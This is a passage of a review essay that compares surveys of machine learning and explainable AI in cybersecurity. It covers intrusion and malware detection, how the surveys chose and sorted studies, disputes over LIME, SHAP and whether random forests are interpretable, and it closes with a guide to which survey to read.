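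## What earlier surveys of machine learning in security covered

Most practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed cared more about correct verdicts than about explanations. For years, reviewers of machine learning in security had similar priorities. They grouped studies by algorithm, data or type of attack, and compared their accuracy, datasets and computing requirements.

Four surveys from 2016 to 2018 are typical. *A Survey of Data Mining and Machine Learning Methods for Cyber Security Intrusion Detection* (Buczak and Guven, 2016) covered attacks on wired networks. *A survey of deep learning-based network anomaly detection* (Kwon et al., 2017) focused on neural networks that detect unusual traffic. *Survey of Machine Learning Techniques for Malware Analysis* (Ucci, Aniello and Baldoni, 2017) reviewed work on Windows programs. *Deep Learning in Information Security* (Thaler, Menkovski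 and Petkovic, 2018) covered the whole security field but only deep learning models.

| Survey | Studies included | How the reviewers chose them | How they sorted them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buczak and Guven | Examples of each main algorithm | Highly cited papers, plus some on emerging methods | Algorithm, type of detection, data used |
| Kwon and colleagues | Recent work on network anomalies | No rule given in the abstract | Type of neural network |
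| Ucci and colleagues | 64 papers | "Bibliographic significance" | Purpose, features, algorithm |
| Thaler and colleagues | 77 papers | Keyword search of leading journals and conferences from 2007 to May 2018, then fixed exclusion rules | Data type, task, network design |

Only Thaler and colleagues describe a search that someone else could repeat. They found 177 papers and discarded 100, including those without experiments or too vague to reproduce.

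### Accuracy, data and running cost

Buczak and Guven wanted to compare detectors by accuracy, but the published figures were not comparable. Many studies used KDD 1999, the dataset from which NSL-KDD was derived, but they tended to use different subsets of its records, so one detector could score higher than another simply because its test was easier.

Running time was easier to compare because it depends mostly on the algorithm. As a rule of thumb, Buczak and Guven considered an algorithm fast enough for live use if its number of steps grows in proportion to *n* or *n* log *n*, where *n* is the number of records. They judged *n*² acceptable for most purposes and *n*³ suitable only for offline work. For a million records, *n* log *n* is about 20 million steps and *n*² is a trillion.

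These figures leave out the computing time needed to explain the verdicts, which can be much longer than the time needed to reach them. At the average speeds that Warnecke and colleagues measured, LIME would need about 34 minutes to explain the 10,098 daily alerts in the earlier example, and LEMNA about 494 hours.

For malware, the main concern was data quality. Ucci and colleagues record where each study got its programs, whether they were labelled manually or automatically, and whether other researchers can obtain the same set. They also name a limitation for each of 26 papers on malware detection. For about half, they cite a small dataset, which in one case had fewer than 100 programs. For several others, they note that malware authors could defeat the method by disguising their code. None of the limitations they list is about whether an analyst could understand the detector's output.

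Ucci and colleagues also propose a field of "malware analysis economics", which would study trade-offs between accuracy, time and cost. Analysts' time is one of the larger costs of running a detector, so explanations that shorten investigations would belong in such a study.

Thaler and colleagues sorted papers by data type because a network that works on one kind of data will probably work on similar data from another field. This makes their survey useful for finding a design to reuse, but less useful as a guide to detectors. More than a third of the papers concern biometrics, such as recognising people from sensor readings, and far fewer concern malware or intrusions.

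Two of the systems that Thaler and colleagues describe were later used as test cases for explanation methods. One is a recurrent network that finds where functions begin in machine code, the task on which Guo and colleagues tested LEMNA. The other is DeepLog, which detects anomalies in logs. Thaler and colleagues explain the design of both and report F1 scores on test data of 98% to 99% for the first and up to 96% for DeepLog. They don't report which bytes or events the networks relied on.

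### Did the reviewers ignore interpretability?

Zhang and colleagues rate 29 earlier surveys in a table and mark nearly all of those from 2016 to 2018 as not covering XAI. This is fair if it means that few of them reviewed explanation methods, but it would be wrong to conclude that the reviewers had not thought about explainability.

Buczak and Guven list four criteria for choosing a method: accuracy, complexity, the time a trained model needs to classify a new case, and how understandable the final solution is. They reasoned that administrators who can understand a model can patch their systems sooner. Their survey was one of the best known of the period and appeared in the same year that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME.

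However, they tabulate the complexity of each algorithm without providing a similar ranking for understandability. They also expected administrators to find useful details, such as the packet type or port number, in the feature values of the flagged traffic. But those values don't show why the detector flagged it. If a detector flags a flow to port 22 that lasted 1.9 seconds, the record looks the same whether the port or the duration caused the alert.

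Thaler and colleagues discuss explanation at greater length. They observe that only a few of the 77 papers they reviewed explain the results, though they do not say how many, and that the lessons other researchers report mostly concern network design. They argue that explanations matter because a forensic investigator may have to present a model's result in court, and a security officer needs to know why an intrusion happened as well as that it happened.

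Thaler and colleagues also list "Model Interpretability" as a research direction. They distinguish understanding how a model works inside from understanding its individual predictions, and they consider the second more important for security. Understanding individual predictions helps an analyst judge an alert, but a developer checking whether the model has learned a shortcut needs to know how it behaves across many inputs.

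Their account of the available methods is brief and not always accurate. They write that Ribeiro and colleagues, among others, extended the classifier with parts that highlight the inputs responsible for its output. But LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues' method, leaves the classifier unchanged.

A more original suggestion appears under another heading, on making models easier to adjust. A developer could train a small network for each feature with a clear meaning, such as the number of files a program opens over time, instead of training one large network on everything the program does. An alert from that small network would mean the number was unusually high. Combining several such networks would give an analyst a readable list of what was abnormal. However, each network would remain a black box, and the detector could miss attacks that show up only in combinations of features.

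By 2019, interpretability had become closer to a requirement. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2019) argues that a result with no identifiable reason is unconvincing, and that a practical detector should be accurate, efficient and interpretable.

The criticism that earlier surveys neglected interpretability is more accurate for the other two. Ucci and colleagues have no category for it. They group algorithms by whether the training data has labels, so decision trees and rule-based classifiers are in the same group as neural networks. A reader who wanted a detector with readable rules would have to search that group for one.

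Some of the purposes in Ucci and colleagues' scheme would still help an analyst understand a file. Some studies identify which parts of a new program resemble known malware, so that the analyst can skip them, and others pick out what is new. This is close to an explanation by example, which most of the practitioners in Mink and colleagues' interviews wanted. Ucci and colleagues also note that some detectors return a confidence value, which analysts can use to decide which files need a closer look.

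Kwon and colleagues describe the main types of deep neural network, review their use in detecting network anomalies, and report their own experiments to show that the approach is feasible. None of the 45 works they cite mentions explanation or interpretability in its title, while about ten concern selecting features or reducing their number.

Reducing the number of features can make a detector easier to understand, depending on how it is done. Dropping 30 of 40 features leaves ten that an analyst can recognise. Principal component analysis, which several of those ten papers use, replaces the original features with weighted sums of them. If one such sum is 0.6 times the duration minus 0.4 times the byte count plus 38 smaller terms, an analyst can learn almost nothing from an attribution to it.

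### What an alert means to the operator

Sommer and Paxson (2010) made the strongest early case for explanation in intrusion detection in *Outside the Closed World*, a critique rather than a survey. They gave five reasons why network operators rarely used machine-learning detectors despite so much research: errors have serious consequences, training data is scarce, normal traffic varies enormously, sound evaluation is difficult, and there is a "semantic gap" between a detector's results and what they mean to the person who has to act on them.

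Sommer and Paxson noted that an anomaly detector flags unusual activity whether or not it is harmful. If it flags the first night of a new backup schedule, it has correctly detected a deviation, but the operator has received a false alarm. An evaluation that measures only how reliably the detector finds deviations would miss this problem. They therefore argued that an evaluation must also answer the operator's question, "What does it mean?"

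Whether a network flow is acceptable depends partly on local rules that are not in the traffic. A university might tolerate file sharing as long as the volume stays low, while a bank might forbid it altogether. No algorithm could learn this difference from the packets alone.

Sommer and Paxson also wanted researchers to find out why a detector gives its correct results. They retell the story, possibly a legend, of a neural network that appeared to recognise tanks in photographs. All the pictures with tanks had cloudy skies and all the others had blue ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee to find the same kind of fault 12 years later.

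Sommer and Paxson's paper belongs in the history of the surveys because it changed what a reviewer could reasonably ask of a detector. Buczak and Guven treat understandability as a property of the algorithm, and rate decision trees above neural networks. Sommer and Paxson asked whether the operator could understand what an alert meant. A decision tree may show that it flagged a flow because the server returned more than 11,000 bytes, but the operator may still have no idea whether anyone attacked the server. The paper appeared six years before LIME, so security researchers did not simply adopt the demand for explanations from the wider XAI literature.

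Their argument applies most strongly to anomaly detectors. If a classifier correctly labels a flow "password guessing", the operator already knows something about what the flow means, whereas the label "malicious" leaves most of the gap open. Feature attribution narrows the gap by showing what made the flow look suspicious, but the operator still needs the local rules and the machine's history to decide whether the flow matters.

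### Explainability in two reviews from 2026

General reviews now treat explainability as a separate topic. In *Integration of AI in Cybersecurity*, Tazili, Mansour and Chkouri (2026) call interpretability and trust vital in security, and explainability is one of four themes in their short review of intrusion detection. The others are generative AI, federated learning (in which several parties train a shared model without pooling their data), and a mixed group of language-processing methods and genetic algorithms. The review covers papers from 2019 onwards, chosen by relevance, recency and number of citations.

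Tazili and colleagues review 15 studies, four of them under explainability. One of the four classifies login attempts with readable rules based on counts of wrong passwords, biometric attempts, and correct passwords typed in an unusual way. The other three apply SHAP to a black-box detector, and one of these also uses LIME. A fifth study, listed under genetic algorithms, also uses SHAP. Tazili and colleagues identify growing use of SHAP as a trend, but the four studies that use it were chosen partly to illustrate the theme, so they cannot show how common it is.

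These surveys describe the explanations mainly by chart type, such as heatmaps and waterfall plots. They do not report what the charts revealed about any detector or whether anyone tested the attributions. They examine detection results more critically. For example, they question a federated detector's scores because the original paper does not describe how its researchers separated the training and test data. Similar scrutiny of the explanations would have been useful, since one of the SHAP studies used CIC-IDS2017, a dataset with known shortcuts.

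In another of these studies, the researchers built two neural networks and explained only the one that trained faster. They chose which model to explain by its computing demands, the old basis for comparing detectors. Tazili and colleagues report this without comment, though they list inattention to explainability as a weakness of many of the works they reviewed.

Liu, Tayeen and colleagues (2026) give explainable intrusion detection less attention in *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems*. They cover it in one of five short background subsections, where they say that explanations help analysts find the cause of an attack and choose a response, and help developers debug the model. They also list it as one of six uses of generative models, because a language model can write an explanation of an alert. Their search terms covered generative models, federated learning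 and intrusion detection but not explanation, so the survey is a poor guide to how much work exists on explaining alerts.

Liu and colleagues organise their survey around four research questions. One is how far researchers can trust synthetic network traffic, which they point out can statistically resemble real traffic and still break protocol rules. None of the four covers how far an analyst can trust a generated explanation, although the ExAI5G texts showed that an explanation can read well and still be wrong.

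## How surveys of explainable AI in security differ in scope

Surveys devoted to explainable AI in security began to appear in 2021, and at least six came out in 2022. They have similar titles but cover different topics. For example, one is limited to intrusion detection, while more than half of the papers reviewed in another are about the security of the explanations themselves.

### The surveys of 2021 to 2023

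*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity*, which Hariharan, Velicheti and colleagues presented at a conference in India in October 2021, briefly reviews terminology, challenges and evaluation metrics. According to Bhusal and colleagues, it covers intrusion detection, malware detection, access control and threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) but does not explain how to put the methods into practice.

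*XAI for Cybersecurity*, by Srivastava, Jhaveri and colleagues, followed in June 2022. It describes common attacks at length, from ransomware to eavesdropping on Wi-Fi, and then presents uses of XAI grouped by industry and by research project. Neupane and colleagues posted their survey of intrusion detection in July. They divide detectors into black-box and white-box (interpretable) ones and propose a general design for an explainable system that keeps people involved.

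Two more surveys came out in August. Zhang and colleagues cover 11 kinds of attack and six areas of use, including healthcare, farming and finance. Nadeem and colleagues sort studies by reader and by four purposes: helping users make decisions, helping designers check a model, checking the explanations, and helping adversaries attack.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Cybersecurity* (Capuano, Fenza and colleagues, 2022) covers far more than the 2021 review with the same main title. Its eight fields include fraud, digital forensics and crypto-jacking, the secret use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. *Explainable artificial intelligence for cybersecurity* (Charmet and colleagues, 2022) covers 50 papers, of which 23 apply XAI to security tasks and 27 concern the security of XAI, including attacks on explanations and defences against them.

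Bhusal and colleagues (2023) combine a review with experiments and expert interviews. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (Rjoub, Bentahar and colleagues, 2023) classifies the literature by threats to networks and digital systems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2023), a systematic review, links security vendors' extensive use of AI to a shortage of qualified staff.

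In the table below, a dash means that the survey's abstract does not mention the subject.

| Survey | Date | Works covered | Tasks | Organised by | Evaluation of explanations | Users | Attacks involving explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hariharan and colleagues | Oct 2021 | – | Four areas | Security area | Metrics | Trust as a motive | – |
| Srivastava and colleagues | June 2022 | – | Security in several industries | Industry and project | – | Brief | One example |
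| Neupane and colleagues | July 2022 | – | Intrusion detection | Black box or white box | Calls for new metrics | Explanations for each kind of reader | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Aug 2022 | Published 2011–2022 | 11 attacks, six areas of use | Attack and industry | Measures listed | In general terms | Separate part |
| Nadeem and colleagues | Aug 2022 | 300+ reviewed, 75 classified | Ten defensive tasks, three kinds of attack | Reader and purpose | One of four purposes | Central | One of four purposes |
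| Capuano and colleagues | 2022 | 300+ | Eight fields | Field | – | – | Noted as a risk |
| Charmet and colleagues | 2022 | 50 | Several tasks | Use of XAI or security of XAI | – | Overloaded analysts as a motive | 27 of the 50 papers |
| Bhusal and colleagues | 2023 | Published after 2010 | Logs, PDF malware, altered images | Explanation method | Central, with experiments | Expert interviews | Discussed as a risk |
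| Rjoub and colleagues | 2023 | – | Networks and digital systems | Threat | – | – | – |

### What the number of works means

The totals in the table count different things. Capuano and colleagues "consider" more than 300 papers. Nadeem and colleagues reviewed a similar number but classified only 75, which they chose as representative of each problem area. Their percentages, such as the 58% of works that support users, therefore describe those 75 papers and may not hold for the field. Similarly, Charmet and colleagues list 27 papers on the security of XAI, 54% of their total, because they chose to give the subject equal standing, not because most researchers work on it.

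Search-engine counts are also a poor measure of the field's size. Srivastava and colleagues found 5,890 Google Scholar results for XAI in 2021, across all subjects. Nadeem and colleagues found more than 2,600 for the same year by combining "explainability", "learning" and "cybersecurity". If all these results were XAI studies, security would account for about 44% of XAI research, which is hard to believe. Many of the 2,600 probably just mention the three search terms. A survey of 75 studies may therefore cover much more of the relevant work than 3%, its share of the 2,600 results.

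The reviewers also searched in different ways:

- Charmet and colleagues searched eight libraries for work from 2000 to 2022, then followed the references in the papers they had chosen.
- Nadeem and colleagues started from 2014, but added older, well-known studies that explain a model without calling it XAI. At least two researchers read each paper.
- Zhang and colleagues used nine search engines and accepted only papers in English.
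- Bhusal and colleagues required at least one sign of standing or openness, such as a leading venue, many citations or public code.

The last rule makes it easier to repeat experiments, but a new method from a little-known group can easily fail it.

Definitions also affect which papers a survey includes. Charmet and colleagues treat "explainable" and "interpretable" as synonyms. Zhang and colleagues searched for both terms but excluded papers they thought were about transparency or intelligibility rather than explainability. The first survey could therefore include a study of a readable rule-based detector that the second would exclude, so the absence of such studies from a survey is weak evidence that none exist.

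### Were Zhang and colleagues the first?

Zhang and colleagues make three claims to novelty, each narrower than the last. In the abstract, they write that there are "no survey research articles that concentrate on XAI applications in cyber security". In the introduction, they say only that there is no comprehensive survey across many security applications. In their list of contributions, they say that no earlier survey had systematically analysed the subject from the perspectives of both defence against attacks and industrial use.

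The claim in Zhang and colleagues' abstract was wrong when they made it. Hariharan and colleagues had presented their review ten months earlier, and Srivastava and colleagues had posted theirs in June. Zhang and colleagues knew about the June survey, because it is one of the 29 earlier works they compare with their own. Those works also include a 2019 literature review by Mathews that covers explainable malware classification alongside language processing and biomedicine. The other surveys of 2022 came out later, Neupane and colleagues' in July, when Zhang and colleagues were still consulting sources, and Nadeem and colleagues' in August. Teams working at the same time could easily have missed each other's work.

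The middle claim depends on what counts as comprehensive. Srivastava and colleagues wrote that no comprehensive review was available yet, and called their own survey comprehensive. Nadeem and colleagues handled the question better, since readers can check their claim against a named earlier survey. They claim the first "SoK" on the subject (a systematisation of knowledge, a type of review common at security conferences), and add in a footnote that Hariharan and colleagues had published a short survey covering a small fraction of the literature.

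The narrowest claim, that Zhang and colleagues' survey is the first to cover both attacks and industries, is the most defensible. Their own table appears to contradict it by crediting Srivastava and colleagues with covering both, but this overstates the earlier survey's treatment of attacks, which it describes mainly as background while organising the uses of XAI by industry. Among the surveys compared here, Zhang and colleagues' is the first to review explainable defences both by attack and by industry.

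### Checking the table of 29 earlier surveys

The table rates whether each work covers each of 11 features, such as types of XAI, datasets and industrial applications, fully, partly or not at all. One entry is *A Survey of Deep Learning Methods for Cyber Security* (Berman, Buczak and colleagues, 2019), a general survey for readers new to deep learning. Four checks found problems.

| Work | Zhang and colleagues' table | Check against the work |
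|---|---|---|
| Resende and Drummond's 2018 survey of random forests for intrusion detection | Two entries under different authors' names, with different ratings on three of 11 features | Both entries refer to the same article |
| Berman and colleagues | Fully covers types of XAI, XAI frameworks and XAI challenges | No heading concerns explanation |
| Mane and Rao's 2021 study | Does not cover cyber attacks | An experiment in detecting attacks, not a survey |
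| Srivastava and colleagues | Does not cover XAI frameworks | Their contributions include XAI-based security frameworks in various industries |

The table lists one article twice, with different ratings on three of 11 features, so small differences between two surveys' ratings mean little.

The ratings for the survey by Berman and colleagues are harder to justify. Its headings cover types of neural network, metrics, datasets and 12 applications, from malware to checking whether a person typed a set of keystrokes. It might mention explanation in passing, but that would not be a classification or a framework. Yet it has full marks on seven features, while the survey by Srivastava and colleagues has full marks on only six. A reader who used the table to find work on XAI in security would therefore rank a general deep-learning survey above one devoted to the subject.

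The list contains at most 25 earlier surveys. One entry is a duplicate, and three others are not surveys: Mane and Rao's experiment, Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes, and a paper by Kuppa and Le-Khac that presents methods of attack.

Zhang and colleagues give their own paper full marks on all 11 features. Srivastava and colleagues rate theirs "high" in all five columns of a table that compares it with five individual studies and no other surveys. Authors choose the columns of such tables to show what their paper adds, so a perfect score is weak evidence of quality. The tables are more useful as reading lists.

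### Is a random forest interpretable?

Nadeem and colleagues class random forests and gradient-boosted trees as black boxes. Charmet and colleagues instead place both among models that can provide explanations without an external method, arguing that the paths through boosted trees show how much each feature contributed to a prediction.

This disagreement matters because tree ensembles are common in intrusion detection. Suppose a reviewer finds 100 detectors, of which 20 are small trees or linear models, 30 are tree ensembles and 50 are neural networks. The share that counts as interpretable is 20% under Nadeem and colleagues' classification and 50% under Charmet and colleagues'. One reviewer could therefore report that researchers neglect interpretable models, while another using the same studies could report that they favour them.

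Nadeem and colleagues' classification is more useful to an analyst. Nobody can read 500 trees, so an analyst given a feature attribution that adds up contributions along their paths still has to trust the calculation. In their table, Nadeem and colleagues sort models by type regardless of size, but they partly allow for this by recording separately how each study used its model.

Surveys also disagree about explanation methods. The broader survey, by Zhang and colleagues, lists saliency maps and Grad-CAM as model-agnostic, meaning they work with any model. Bhusal and colleagues correctly point out that Grad-CAM works only with convolutional networks. It needs the network's feature maps, so a developer who chose it for a random forest after reading the broader survey would be unable to run it.

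### Why two surveys recommend different detectors

Neupane and colleagues prefer black-box detectors with post-hoc explanations, whereas Nadeem and colleagues argue for interpretable detectors. They differ partly because they set out to review different things.

Neupane and colleagues start from the intrusion detection systems that researchers were building, many of which used deep learning because of its high detection rates. They ask how to make these systems useful to staff in a security operations centre. From that starting point, adding explanations to an existing model looks more practical than replacing it.

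Nadeem and colleagues also cover adversaries and designers, who have to find out whether a model works for the right reasons. Checking the explanations is one of their four purposes, so they reviewed studies in which post-hoc methods failed. In their botnet example, they found cases where SHAP or LIME could mislead a developer. They would have had less reason to recommend other methods if they had reviewed only successful uses of SHAP.

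Neither survey settles the question. Nadeem and colleagues' example used a single dataset, and the high detection rates that support Neupane and colleagues' view come largely from the flawed benchmarks described earlier. A developer would learn more by training both kinds of detector on the same corrected data.

Zhang and colleagues present the conflict between accuracy and interpretability as generally established, on the grounds that the best-performing algorithms are often the least explainable. Rudin, whose article is among their 29 earlier works, disputes this. A survey of 11 attacks and six areas of use has little room for such disputes, so a short statement in it may not be the result of a comparison.

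### LIME and SHAP in two reviews

Bhusal and colleagues criticise Nadeem and colleagues for relying on LIME and SHAP in their one worked example, since earlier research had found these methods unreliable. This criticism is weaker than it sounds because the earlier tests applied LIME and Kernel SHAP to neural networks, while the worked example explained boosted trees. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did better in Bhusal and colleagues' experiments, but they could not have been used in the worked example because trees have no useful gradients.

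Bhusal and colleagues limited their review mainly to deep learning, and their main finding has the same limit. They report that methods which pass information back through a network identify relevant features better than methods which alter the input, such as LIME and SHAP. But even on their own three tasks, the best method varied:

- For the DeepLog alert described earlier, LIME and Integrated Gradients matched a specialist's expectations better than DeepLIFT did.
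- For PDF malware, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT produced the same ten features in the same order, while LIME's list was very different. As in the protocol-aware audit, agreement between these two methods is weak evidence of accuracy.
- For pictures that an attacker had altered to fool a classifier, plain gradients differed measurably between altered and normal images. Integrated Gradients did not show a statistically significant difference.

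In the third task, the researchers used the attributions to detect altered images. They measured the spread of values in each attribution and rejected images whose spread was unusual. On handwritten digits, this had a precision of 99.4% and caught 93.6% of the altered images. On small colour photographs, a different measure of spread gave similar figures of 99.6% and 93.5%, but the measure that worked best for digits caught only 82.9% of the altered photographs. Anyone using the method would therefore have to choose the measure on separate data first.

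They also conclude that current explanation methods have very poor usability. For each task, they rated how well the explanations fitted expert knowledge and how far someone could act on them.

| Task | Fit with expert knowledge | Help in deciding what to do |
|---|---|---|
| Log anomalies | Low | Low |
| PDF malware | Medium | Low to medium |
| Altered images | Low | Low |

Bhusal and colleagues base their ratings for logs and malware on an interview with one specialist in each area. The log specialist needed help to read the coloured tables and asked for a confidence level beside each ranking. This feedback is useful to designers, but two specialists cannot show how security staff in general would respond. The other surveys do not run comparable tests, so Bhusal and colleagues still offer more direct evidence on usability than a count of published methods could.

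### Benefits and risks

A survey's purpose can also affect how safe explanations look. Srivastava and colleagues set out to show why security needs XAI, and write that with it "biases in the datasets could be completely eliminated". Explanations alone cannot eliminate biases. Drichel and Meyer, for example, also had to change the data and retrain their detector.

Charmet and colleagues instead examine explanations as something an attacker could manipulate or learn from. A team that read only their survey might decide not to show explanations to anyone. Capuano and colleagues call XAI a "double-edged sword" because it improves security practice but can also expose the system to attack. The risk depends on who can see the explanations, as it does with counterfactuals.

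### Newer surveys

Later surveys tend to cover a single area. Saqib and colleagues and *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Malware Analysis* (2024) both cover malware. They have room to discuss how explaining named app features differs from explaining raw bytes, which a survey of eight or 11 subjects has to cover briefly. The 2024 survey also found that most research concerns Android, an imbalance that a broader count of "malware" studies would not show.

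*Cybersecurity is the True Frontier for Generative AI Success or Failure* (2026) still cites Capuano and colleagues' survey, along with two narrower ones. Sarker, Janicke and colleagues (2024) cover digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a physical system such as a factory. Rastogi, Dhanuka and colleagues (2025) cover threat intelligence.

A 2025 review of 135 studies concerns Industry 5.0, a term for manufacturing in which people and automated systems work closely together. It covers nearly twice the number that Nadeem and colleagues classified, but this does not show that it is more thorough, because the reviews differ in scope. For example, a detector for a factory may have to recognise dangerous commands to a machine, and a survey of office networks would have no reason to include such a detector.

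Mohale and Obagbuwa published two papers in 2025 whose titles are easy to confuse. One is a systematic review of explainable intrusion detection, which suits readers who want an overview of the literature. The other, *Evaluating machine learning-based intrusion detection systems with explainable AI*, evaluates detectors, so it doesn't count as a second survey that reached the same conclusions.

Oriaro and Mishra (2025) return to a broad scope in *Improving cybersecurity through explainable artificial intelligence*, a systematic review of five domains. They focus particularly on how explanations connect threat detection with human understanding, and they name regulatory compliance as one of the problems AI has brought to security. The 2026 reviews by Tazili and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, treat explanation as one theme in a wider account of intrusion detection.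 They are more recent than the specialised surveys but contain much less about explanation methods.

### Which survey to read

| Question | Start with | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| How have researchers explained intrusion detectors? | Neupane and colleagues, then Mohale and Obagbuwa's review | The first favours black boxes with post-hoc explanations |
| What exists for fraud, forensics or crypto-jacking? | Capuano and colleagues | Coverage ends in 2022 |
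| What exists for a particular attack or industry? | Zhang and colleagues | Check the comparison table and technical labels |
| Who needs an explanation, and for what? | Nadeem and colleagues | The 75 studies are a selection |
| How can a developer test explanations? | Bhusal and colleagues | Mostly neural networks, few experts |
| How could attackers exploit or manipulate explanations? | Charmet and colleagues, then Nadeem and colleagues | Their shares of papers do not measure the risk |
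| Which threats to networks does the research address? | Rjoub and colleagues | Organised by threat, not by reader |
| How do explanations of malware detectors work? | Saqib and colleagues, then the 2024 malware survey | Most of the evidence concerns Android |
| What applies to modern factories? | The 2025 review of 135 studies | Results may not carry over to office networks |

Zhang and colleagues' survey is also useful for finding datasets, because it lists them by type of attack with a short description and the number of citations. A heavily cited dataset can still be flawed. NSL-KDD has 3,730 citations in the list but contains no modern attacks. The entry for CIC-IDS2017 describes the dataset's attacks and features but not its faults. The list also gives 5,360 malicious apps for Drebin, whereas Arp and colleagues reported 5,560. It is therefore safer to take a dataset's figures from the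 original paper and look for a later audit before training a detector on it.
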